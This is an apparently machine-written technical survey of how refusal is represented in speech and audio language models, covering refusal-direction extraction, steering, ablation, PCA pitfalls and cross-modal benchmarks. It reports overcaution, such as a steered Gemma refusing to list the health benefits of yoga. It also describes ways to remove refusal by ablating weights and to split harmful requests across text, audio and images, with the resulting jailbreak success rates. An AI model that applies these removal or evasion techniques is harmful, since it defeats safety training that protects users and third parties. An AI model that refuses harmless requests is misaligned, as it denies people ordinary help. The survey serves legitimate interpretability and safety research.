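# Shared Safety Representations in Speech and Audio Language Models

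## Speech-language models and the idea of a safety direction

A speech-language model is a language model that takes audio as well as text. Developers usually build one by attaching an audio front end to an existing text model, called the backbone, which in most cases has already learned to refuse harmful written requests. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites early findings that speech-language models comply with harmful speech far more often than with harmful text. These findings raise the question of how much of the backbone's safety training carries over to spoken requests.

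Examining a model's internal states is one way to find out whether safety work on text carries over to speech. Research on text models suggests that refusal depends on a small number of directions in the space of those states. If spoken and written versions of a harmful request shift the states along the same direction, a correction computed from text might also protect against harmful audio; otherwise, speech needs its own safety work.

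### From a sound wave to a first word

Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, accepts text, audio, images and video. If a user types "How can I make a fake bank statement?", an example from Lin and colleagues, a tokenizer splits the question into about ten pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 151,643. The model then looks up one stored vector, called an embedding, for each piece.

Now suppose the user says it aloud. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the system resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder, a network descended from the speech recogniser Whisper, turns this chart into one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds. Three seconds of speech therefore yield about 75 vectors, which need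 not line up with words. A projector maps each vector into the backbone's input space, so that it has the same format as a token embedding. In recent versions of Ultravox, another speech-language model, the text prompt contains a placeholder that the software replaces with the audio vectors.

From here on, both requests go through the same layers. Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone has 28 of them, by the count of Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the scores at the final position of the prompt determine the first token of the answer. That token reveals a lot, because refusals tend to open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Foo and Lee turn this habit into a number, the refusal margin:

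$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $x$, $R$ is a list of refusal openers, and $C$ is a list of compliance openers. A higher $G$ means a stronger tendency to refuse. $G$ measures only the first token, and a model that starts with "Sure" may still say nothing harmful. Studies of behaviour therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully.

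The chat template makes the spoken and typed versions of a request comparable. It wraps each request and ends with the same few tokens, whether the request came as 75 audio vectors or ten text tokens. Any difference in the model's state at the last position must therefore come from what the layers gathered from earlier positions. Foo and Lee measure the backbone's state at this last position. The projector's output has no equivalent position, so there they average over the audio vectors of a clip.

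### How far audio training changes the backbone

Most speech-language models have an encoder, a projector and a backbone, but they differ in how much training on audio changed the backbone's weights. If the weights changed, the backbone may no longer represent harmful text as the original text-only model did.

In version 0.4 of Ultravox, Fixie AI froze both the backbone (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta) and the Whisper encoder, and trained only the adapter between them. According to the model card for version 0.3, Fixie AI trained the adapter so that the model's logits would match those of the text-based Llama backbone. This trains the adapter to make speech produce the same outputs as text, but doesn't directly constrain the model's intermediate states.

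DeSTA2.5-Audio also has a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its backbone and a frozen Whisper. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only a Q-Former, a small transformer in which 64 learned query vectors collect information from four layers of the Whisper encoder. It accounts for most of the 131 million trainable parameters in a model of 8.8 billion. They gave the backbone written descriptions of audio clips, recorded its answers, and trained the Q-Former so that the backbone would give the same answers from the audio. When a clip contains speech, Whisper also transcribes it, and the backbone receives the transcript's embeddings along with the audio features. A harmful spoken request therefore reaches the backbone partly as ordinary text, which complicates every later comparison.

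Much more of each Qwen model can change during audio training. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the weights of both the encoder and the Qwen-7B backbone as trainable. The team then optimised the model on pairs of good and bad answers to prompts that contained audio, so some of its preference training used sound directly. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the Qwen team locked the backbone while training first the adapters and then the encoders, then unlocked everything for a stage that included 300 billion audio-related tokens. For *Audio Flamingo 3*, Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland also started from a Qwen backbone, Qwen-2.5-7B, but used their own variant of Whisper, which they had retrained on captions of speech, sounds and music.

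Training on audio can damage abilities that the backbone language model already had. Lu and colleagues report that SALMONN, an earlier speech-language model, lost about half of its backbone's ability to follow instructions on a test designed to measure this loss, while DeSTA2.5 lost none. Refusal is a different behavior, but it would be surprising if fine-tuning that can halve instruction-following never damaged refusal.

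All these models now have successors. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) keeps the encoder, projector and backbone pre-trained only on text, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a new encoder that emits 6.25 vectors per second, a quarter of the older rate. The basic design is the same, but results from the older models may not apply in detail to the newer ones.

### Activations, directions and two ways to intervene

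At every position in the prompt the backbone holds a vector of several thousand numbers, the activation, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out normalisation, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}_i^{(l)})$$

Attention ($\mathrm{Attn}$) brings in information from the positions up to and including $i$, and the $\mathrm{MLP}$, a small network, transforms the result at that position alone. Because each layer adds its output to the activation, it makes sense to measure how much of an activation lies along a given direction, and to increase or remove that component.

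The usual way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means. Run the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at one layer and position, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Everything depends on what goes into the two sets. Lin and colleagues distinguish a contrast between harmful and safe requests from one between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The formula is identical, but the resulting vectors need not be, and much apparent disagreement between studies could come from this choice. (Another family of methods, which Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, mention among their predecessors, takes principal components of the differences instead of their average.)

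Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs. Ablation removes the activation's component along the unit vector $r = v/\|v\|$:

$$h' = h + a\,v \qquad \text{(steering)}$$

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r \qquad \text{(ablation)}$$

In two dimensions, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = r = (1, 0)$, steering with $a = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$ and ablation gives $(0, 4)$. Foo and Lee also rescale the ablated vector to its original length of 5, giving $(0, 5)$, so that the loss of length can't explain the effect.

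To compare a direction $u$ from speech with a direction $v$ from text, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are still 60 degrees apart, and only a quarter of the squared length of either lies along the other.

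### The refusal direction in text models

This line of work began in June 2024 with a result on text alone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. From these many candidate directions, they kept the one that, on a separate validation set, best suppressed refusal when ablated and best produced it when added, with little other change to the model.

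They then tested the effects of removing and adding the vector. When they ablated it at every layer and position, the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful instructions. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article claiming that a president used heroin, which it had previously refused to write. When they added the vector at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

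Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the activations. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the attack success rate of Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, but reached 79.9% without that prompt. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the edit hadn't simply broken the models. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, dropped consistently.

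They presented this as an existence proof, not a careful account of how best to find the direction. Later work on text models found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions across 11 sets of refusals, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises studies that found cones of refusal directions and a separate direction for harmfulness.

### Three ways to share a direction

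The claim that speech and text share a safety direction can mean three different things.

- Same geometry: the vector from spoken prompts and the vector from written prompts point roughly the same way.
- Same causal effect: adding or removing the vector from one kind of input changes refusal on the other kind.
- Same meaning: the vector stands for the same thing in both cases, such as the harmfulness of the request.

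Geometry is the easiest to measure, and there are reasons to expect some overlap. The Qwen team writes that the representations in Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone mainly reflect similarity of meaning, not sound. But a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts even if it has no effect on the model's output. Foo and Lee build their study around this distinction between what an observer can decode from an activation and what the output depends on. Two vectors could have a cosine near 1 at a layer where deleting either one doesn't change the output.

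Successful steering also does not show that two directions are closely aligned. Suppose that refusal depends only on the activation's component along a unit vector $r$, and that an engineer steers with another unit vector $u$ at an angle $\theta$ to it. Adding $a\,u$ changes the component along $r$ by $a\cos\theta$. At a cosine of 0.5, doubling $a$ gives the full effect, but it also pushes the activation a long way perpendicular to $r$, which may garble the answer. Ablation requires closer alignment. If the rest of the activation has no component along $u$, removing $u$ leaves a fraction $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of the component along $r$, which is three quarters at a cosine of 0.5. A text vector could therefore steer speech successfully but fail to prevent refusal when ablated, in the same model and at the same layer.

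Meaning is the hardest of the three to establish, because showing that a direction affects refusals doesn't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their directions remains unclear, and that "refusal direction" is a label for what the vector does. It might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. With the vector added, Gemma's answer described yoga as potentially harmful. This would be expected if the vector meant "harm", but also if it only meant "begin with a refusal" and the model then generated a reason to fit that opening. Differences between the prompts can also affect what a vector encodes. Foo and Lee wrote their harmless prompts from templates, while their harmful ones were natural commands, so their vector may partly encode the style of the request. They therefore call it refusal-linked and not harm-specific.

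A shared meaning would not guarantee the other two either. A model could detect harm in speech and in text along two separate directions. An observer would correctly label both directions "harmful", but a vector from one would have little effect on the other.

With speech, another possibility is that the vector tracks the words. All the clips in Foo and Lee's main experiments are synthetic voices reading written prompts verbatim, so a backbone that internally recovers the transcript could treat the request as text. In DeSTA2.5, the backbone receives the transcript explicitly. Such a model would share the direction between speech and text, perhaps completely, but the direction would cover only what a transcript preserves. A threat conveyed by tone of voice, with nothing objectionable in the words, would be a different test.

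## How principal component methods find a safety subspace

A difference in means produces only one vector. If refusal depends on several directions, or if speech and text share some of them but not others, researchers need to extract a small set of directions from many vectors. They usually use singular value decomposition (SVD) or principal component analysis (PCA), which rank directions by how much of the data lies along each. The top few directions and all their combinations form a candidate safety subspace. It is only a candidate because neither method uses information about what the model does with a direction.

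### Computing the components

Write $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ numbers, as the columns of a matrix $X$. The first direction is the unit vector along which the columns have the largest total squared component:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot x_i)^2$$

The second direction maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to $u_1$, the third among directions perpendicular to the first two, and so on. SVD computes all of them at once by factoring the matrix as $X = U \Sigma W^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Direction $j$ accounts for a share $\sigma_j^2 / \sum_m \sigma_m^2$ of the total squared length.

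Keeping only the first $k$ columns of $U$ gives a subspace of $k$ dimensions. The part of an activation $h$ that lies inside it is $UU^\top h$, so ablating the whole subspace means

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

which for $k = 1$ is the ablation of a single direction. Components have no preferred sign, since $u$ and $-u$ fit equally well. This makes no difference to ablation, but anyone who wants to steer with a component must first work out which end means refusal.

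PCA adds one step before the factoring: it subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ from every column. The shares are then shares of the variance. This step, called centring, can completely change what the first component means. For any unit vector $u$,

$$\sum_i (u \cdot x_i)^2 = n\,(u \cdot \bar{x})^2 + \sum_i \big(u \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)^2$$

The first term on the right measures what the vectors have in common, and the second measures how they differ. Uncentred SVD maximises their sum, while PCA maximises only the second term.

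### Three vectors and three meanings of a first component

Suppose a model has activations with only two dimensions. Its refusal vector is $(4, 1)$ for written requests, $(4, -1)$ for spoken ones, and $(2, 0)$ for requests split between text and audio.

Without centring, the squared coordinates add up to $16 + 16 + 4 = 36$ horizontally and $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ vertically. The cross terms cancel, so the principal components are the two axes. The first is $(1, 0)$, the direction that all three vectors share, and it accounts for $36/38$, or 95%, of the total squared length.

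PCA first subtracts the mean, $(10/3, 0)$, which leaves $(2/3, 1)$, $(2/3, -1)$ and $(-4/3, 0)$. The horizontal squares now add up to $8/3$ and the vertical ones to 2, so the first component is again $(1, 0)$, with 57% of the variance. But a vector's coordinate along it now measures how much more or less refusal the vector contains than average, not the total amount. The coordinate is positive for text and audio and negative for the mixture.

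If we drop the mixture and run PCA on text and audio alone, the mean is $(4, 0)$ and the remainders are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The first component is therefore $(0, 1)$, the difference between the modalities. It explains 100% of the variance because two points always lie on a line. Yet the two original vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine of $15/17$, or about 0.88.

| Vectors | Centred | First component | Share | What it captures |
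|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, audio, mixture | No | (1, 0) | 95% | The direction they share |
| Text, audio, mixture | Yes | (1, 0) | 57% | Differences in strength |
| Text, audio | Yes | (0, 1) | 100% | Difference between modalities |

A large first component can mean that the vectors share a direction, differ in strength, or differ by type of input, and the percentage of variance it explains doesn't show which. All three cases appear in the analysis of Qwen2.5-Omni in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

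Centring can also hide a shared direction completely. For example, if eleven vectors have equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, uncentred SVD assigns 6/11 (55%) of the total squared length to their common axis and less than 5% to each of the other ten components. After centring, ten components remain with exactly 10% each, just as if the vectors had nothing in common. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) skip centring because they want the space that their steering vectors span, including whatever the vectors share.

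### What researchers put into the matrix

Each column of $X$ can be the activation for a harmful prompt minus the activation for a paired harmless one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) stack 200 such differences in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. The average of these columns is the difference in means, so centring removes the vector that most studies steer with. PCA then finds the main ways the differences vary from pair to pair. This variation may reflect how strongly the model reacts to each harmful prompt, which would be useful to know, but it may also reflect the prompt's length or a topic such as chemistry.

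The average can mix several concepts, so it is worth looking beyond it. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on differences between activations from unsafe and safe answers. They found components linked to rejection inside the single "unsafe" vector, and removing only those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

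The columns can also be finished refusal vectors, one for each type of input or harm, as in the worked example. The matrix then has far fewer columns, often under a dozen. The researcher usually wants the axis the vectors have in common, and uncentred SVD is the natural choice for finding it. PCA is useful for describing how the vectors differ.

A third kind of matrix contains no harmful prompts at all. Lin and colleagues run PCA on the activations of harmless spoken requests and remove the resulting subspace from their refusal vector $v$, so that steering disturbs harmless requests less:

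$$v_\perp = v - UU^\top v$$

If $v = (3, 4)$ and the harmless activations vary mostly along $(1, 0)$, the corrected vector is $(0, 4)$. The weakness of this method is that variance doesn't always reflect importance. Centred PCA finds the directions along which harmless requests differ, so it can't find a feature that has the same value in all of them, however much the model relies on it.

PCA can also extend an existing direction into a subspace. Foo and Lee suspected that testing only one direction at the projector might be too narrow. They kept their difference in means $r$, removed its component from the projector outputs for harmful clips, and added the top $k - 1$ principal components of the remainder to form a $k$-dimensional subspace, with $k$ up to 16. These components again capture the most variance, so the test could still miss a refusal signal that is small compared with the ordinary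 variation between clips.

### Checking a subspace

With only a few vectors, the first principal component explains a large share of the variance even if the vectors are unrelated. After centring, $n$ vectors span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so this share is at least $1/(n-1)$, which is 17% for seven vectors and 50% for three. Unrelated vectors of equal length are very close to this minimum, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular and no direction stands out. The 57% in the worked example is therefore only slightly more than three unrelated vectors would give.

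This baseline fails when the vectors have unequal lengths. For example, if six of seven perpendicular vectors have equal length and the seventh is three times as long, the first component explains 61% of the variance, even though the vectors have no direction in common. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before PCA removes this effect. Alternatively, researchers can shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, recompute everything, and measure how much variance the first component explains by chance.

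Comparisons between two subspaces need a random baseline. If the columns of $U_t$ and $U_a$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the text and audio subspaces, the singular values of $U_t^\top U_a$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. A value of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction, and all zeros mean that they are perpendicular. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is $k/d$. With $k = 10$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 0.2%, so even a modest overlap would be well above chance, though this would not show that the overlap is related to safety.

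Held-out prompts guard against a different error, overfitting. Any 200 difference vectors fit perfectly into a subspace of 200 dimensions, and the leading components can reflect accidents of the sample. New prompts of the same kind are a weak test because they may share those accidents. Foo and Lee instead withheld entire harm categories (drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and fraud) and fitted their directions on the rest.

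Researchers must also choose $k$. A common rule is to keep the smallest number of components that reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$K = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

The effective rank $K$ depends on the threshold $\tau$. In the uncentred worked example, $K$ is 1 at a threshold of 90% and 2 at 95%, because $36/38$ is about 94.7%. $K$ is the number of directions needed to describe the vectors, which may differ from the number needed to control refusal.

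Wang, Miehling and colleagues therefore define dimension by how well a subspace controls behaviour. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if control improves as the subspace grows to $t$ dimensions and barely improves after that, both for adding the behaviour and for ablating it. They count an intervention as a success only if the answer also remains coherent. Otherwise, a large ablation could make the model's output incoherent and still count as stopping a refusal.

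Intervention is also the only one of these checks that shows whether the model uses the subspace. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly along their direction, yet ablating it there hardly changed the refusal margin. An intervention needs its own controls, either random subspaces with the same number of dimensions or, for a stricter test, a direction fitted to the difference between two sets of benign prompts.

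### Why a t-SNE plot cannot show that a subspace is absent

Papers often show activations as a scatter plot instead of reporting principal components. For example, Lin and colleagues infer from a t-SNE plot of Qwen2-Audio activations that harmful and safe speech have no shared subspace for steering. A t-SNE plot can't support this claim, because t-SNE is nonlinear and doesn't preserve the directions in activation space that define a subspace.

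t-SNE first turns distances in the full space into probabilities $p_{ij}$, which are high when points $i$ and $j$ are close neighbours. It then moves the points around on a flat page until the corresponding probabilities $q_{ij}$, computed from distances on the page, resemble the originals. Formally, it minimises

$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

When two points are far apart, $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, so their own term adds almost nothing to this sum. The method keeps them apart in the plot, but their exact distance and the orientation of one cluster relative to another have little influence on the result.

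For example, activations for safe text might lie at $(0, 0)$, harmful text at $(1, 0)$, safe audio at $(0, 10)$ and harmful audio at $(1, 10)$. The step from safe to harmful is $(1, 0)$ in both modalities, so the safety direction is identical. t-SNE would probably draw text and audio as separate clusters, and it could rotate or mirror either one. The step from safe to harmful might then point right in one cluster and down in the other. A reader would conclude from the plot that the directions differ, but the cosine between them in the original activations is 1, which shows that they are the same.

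PCA plots have the advantage that their axes are real directions in activation space, but they usually show only the two directions with the most variance. Two groups that overlap in such a plot can still be perfectly separable along the thirtieth component. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, used PCA to plot prompts about positive and negative emotions, and in the last layer they saw separate clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions. They then trained linear classifiers on the full activations and tested them on held-out emotions, which is a much better test of whether a direction exists. The classifiers' accuracy jumped at about 2,000 dimensions.

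### How many dimensions refusal has in text models

Text models let researchers study how many dimensions refusal has without having to account for a second modality. Estimates range from one to at least five, partly because studies measure different things. The number of directions needed to control refusal can be smaller than the number that can each control it alone.

To find how many dimensions a safety subspace needs, Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. They built these with PCA, SVD and K-means, which sorts the differences into $k$ clusters and uses the average of each as a direction. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Adding more hardly improved steering, and ablating a single direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests. All three methods gave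 reliable control in Qwen, but only SVD and K-means did in Llama. The reason may be that PCA, unlike the other two, centres the differences and so removes their average.

General refusal was harder to control than safety refusal. The same team instructed models to refuse or to answer harmless questions and computed subspaces from the contrast. Even when five dimensions were ablated, Llama continued to refuse, and Qwen's answers became less coherent. Ablating the safety subspace also had little effect on these instructed refusals, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal depend on different directions. But some of the difference may come from where the activations were taken. The safety contrast uses activations from the end of a prompt, while the general contrast uses activations from the end of a complete answer.

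*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer and harmless requests that models wrongly decline. It computes one difference-in-means direction for each. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs are nearly perpendicular. Random directions would have cosines much closer to zero, but most of the 11 contrasts use the same pool of benign prompts, which alone can produce a cosine of 0.5. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the benign pool are all equally far from each other. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the benign average meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing else in common. Evidence for a shared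 core therefore has to come from interventions.

Steering gave much the same trade-off along all 11 directions, with models refusing more harmless requests as they refused more harmful ones. At the strength reported for Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both. The similarity at this strength means little, since any vector that makes a model refuse almost everything would give the same result. The paper also reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though the non-safety directions saturated at slightly higher strengths. The style of refusal differed between directions; for instance, steering along the direction from prompts that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human.

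Ablation separated the directions more clearly. In Gemma, ablating any one of them turned at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts into non-refusals, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81%. Ablating the mixed direction turned 70% in Llama-3-8B and 87% in Qwen-7B-Chat. A common axis would explain this pattern. If 11 equally long vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.5, each has a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. Ablating one of them leaves 45% of the component along the average, while ablating the average removes all of it. But the low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction alone made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse.

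In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) report a much lower-dimensional subspace. They trained a linear classifier on activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 subtypes of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix. At a threshold of 95%, the matrix had an effective rank of 1 in every layer but one. Taken at face value, this result means that the model represents all these harms along nearly the same line.

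The shared baseline is a bigger problem here. The classifiers all used the same ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as safe examples. Suppose the directions were mean differences, and harmful questions as a group lay five times as far from those ten prompts as the subtypes lie from their own average. The first component would then get 25/26, or 96%, of the squared length, whether the distance reflected harm or just the style of the questions. The classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same data but only 65% on other datasets, which is consistent with their having learned something specific to these prompts.

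The interventions don't settle whether the subspace is effectively one-dimensional. Ablating the entire subspace and ablating only its dominant direction each raised the share of safe responses on 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%. Shah and colleagues read the match as support for a single dimension, but two ablations with almost no effect would give similar results regardless of the number of dimensions. Subtracting the dominant direction worked better, cutting the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. Oddly, removing "harmfulness" made the model slightly safer, whereas Arditi and colleagues had disabled refusal by ablating the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The two studies have probably found different directions.

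All of these methods start from activations and test behaviour afterwards. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses gradient descent to train a direction for its effect on behaviour. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, with as little change as possible to its other answers. The trained directions had smaller side effects than the difference in means. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 51.4.

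They then searched for several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone, not a full subspace, because a negative weight would push against refusal. Cones with up to five dimensions were found in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. As dimensions were added, the weakest of 256 sampled directions became much less effective, especially in smaller models. These results are consistent with a steering dimensionality of one, since a single direction can be sufficient even when many others would also work. PCA could easily miss most of these directions because they need not have high variance.

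Perpendicular components are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because the nonlinear layers in between mix the two. When they added a penalty for this interference, they still found several directions that affected refusal, and in Gemma 2 2B ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference in means. PCA and SVD have no such penalty and return perpendicular directions for any data, so a "refusal" component and a "modality" component can look independent at one layer and still affect each other in later layers.

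## The view that speech and text share one refusal direction

On this view, a harmful request moves the activation along the same direction whether someone types it or says it aloud, so a backbone that has learned to refuse harmful text already has the direction it needs to refuse harmful speech. If a model still answers harmful audio, either the signal along this direction is too weak, or the audio has shifted the activation into a region where the direction no longer separates refusals from answers.

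Wang and colleagues argue in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* that the signal is weak. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for displacement in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. Both groups studied omni-modal models, which are speech-language models that also take images and video. If either is right, developers could make speech input safer by strengthening or unblocking a signal the model already has.

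### The same request in eleven formats

A benchmark of spoken requests may contain milder or stranger requests than a written one, which makes it hard to compare modalities. Wang and colleagues therefore built AdvBench-Omni by converting a single set of requests into 11 formats. The set combines the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an established text benchmark, with 500 harmless requests, which gives 11,220 inputs across all formats. They used a speech synthesiser to read the requests aloud. For images and video, they displayed the words in black on white, because a picture of a bomb doesn't mean the same as a sentence about making one.

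The remaining formats combine two or three types of input. For these, GPT-5 split each request so that neither part was enough by itself. "How to make a bomb?" became the written question "How can I make the thing in the image?" and an image of the word "bomb".

On this benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in each single format, including speech, but only about 75% of those that mixed formats. MiniCPM-o-2.6, another omni-modal model, refused about 50% of the mixed requests. In a separate run without a system prompt, Qwen refused 83.7% of requests split between text and audio, compared with 78.9% for text and images and 74.2% for text and video.

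Mixing modalities also meant splitting the request, so either could have caused the drop. A model might miss a request split across two places even if both were text. Splitting requests between two text fields would test this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern and reply that real attackers would exploit the need to combine the parts. That is a good reason to care about the benchmark, but it doesn't show that mixing modalities caused the drop.

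The scoring may also overstate how safe the models are. The judge, another language model, is given only the answer and marks it as safe if it is a refusal or has nothing to do with harm. A model that misheard a recording and talked about something harmless instead would be marked as safe, just like one that refused.

### Direction and length

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal vector for each format in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by taking the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests in that format. They compared the vectors from the other formats with the one from text.

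| Input | Cosine with text vector | Length relative to text vector |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.974 | 1.007 |
| Image | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Video | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Text with image, audio or video | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Of all the formats, speech comes closest to text. A cosine of 0.974 corresponds to an angle of 13 degrees, and the two vectors have practically the same length. (Another measurement on the same model put the cosine lower, at 0.76, so the exact figure probably depends on the prompts and the layer.)

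This is strong evidence for a common direction, but the direction need not be specific to safety. Both vectors come from the same 520 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so any other difference between the two sets, such as style, is also in both vectors and raises the cosine. A useful control would be to compute the speech and text vectors for the difference between two sets of harmless requests, such as requests about cooking and about finance. If their cosine were also about 0.97, the result would show that the backbone represents the content of clear synthetic speech much as it represents text, whether or not that content relates to refusal.

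The cosine and the length ratio together determine how much of the text signal a format retains. If $v_i$ is the vector for format $i$, $\theta_i$ its angle to the text vector and $\rho_i$ its relative length, then

$$\frac{v_i \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{\|v_{\text{text}}\|^2} = \rho_i \cos\theta_i$$

For audio this is 0.98, and for mixed inputs it could be as low as $0.45 \times 0.73 = 0.33$ if the same format has both the lowest length and the lowest cosine.

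Wang and colleagues conclude that mixed inputs lose refusals mainly because the vector shrinks, and secondarily because it turns. In their decomposition, length accounts for 88.3% of the variance and direction for 9.8%. Length also contributes more to the loss at the extremes of the ranges in the table, where the natural logarithm is −0.80 for length (0.45) and −0.31 for direction (0.73).

The exact percentages are less certain because the paper describes the calculation in two ways. The main text uses a log-linear decomposition, while the appendix adds the variance of the activations' lengths to the variance of their cosines with the text vector. These quantities have different units, and only the cosine is bounded (between −1 and 1), so length could dominate the sum almost automatically. The reported shares probably come from the log-linear version, because they add up to 98.1%, whereas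 the appendix formula would give exactly 100%.

A short average vector also does not show that the signal is weak in every request. The vector would be about half as long if every split request produced half the usual signal, or if the model fully recognised half of the requests and completely missed the others. Amplifying the signal should help with every request in the first case, but in the second there would be nothing to amplify in the requests that the model missed.

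Wang and colleagues also tracked the signal through the layers. They measured the refusal strength of an input $x$ by

$$p(x) = \frac{(h(x) - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}) \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{\|v_{\text{text}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{safe}}$ is the average activation for harmless text. By construction, harmless text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1. Harmful requests in a single format stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Mixed requests rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7. Wang and colleagues call this fall "Mid-layer Dissolution".

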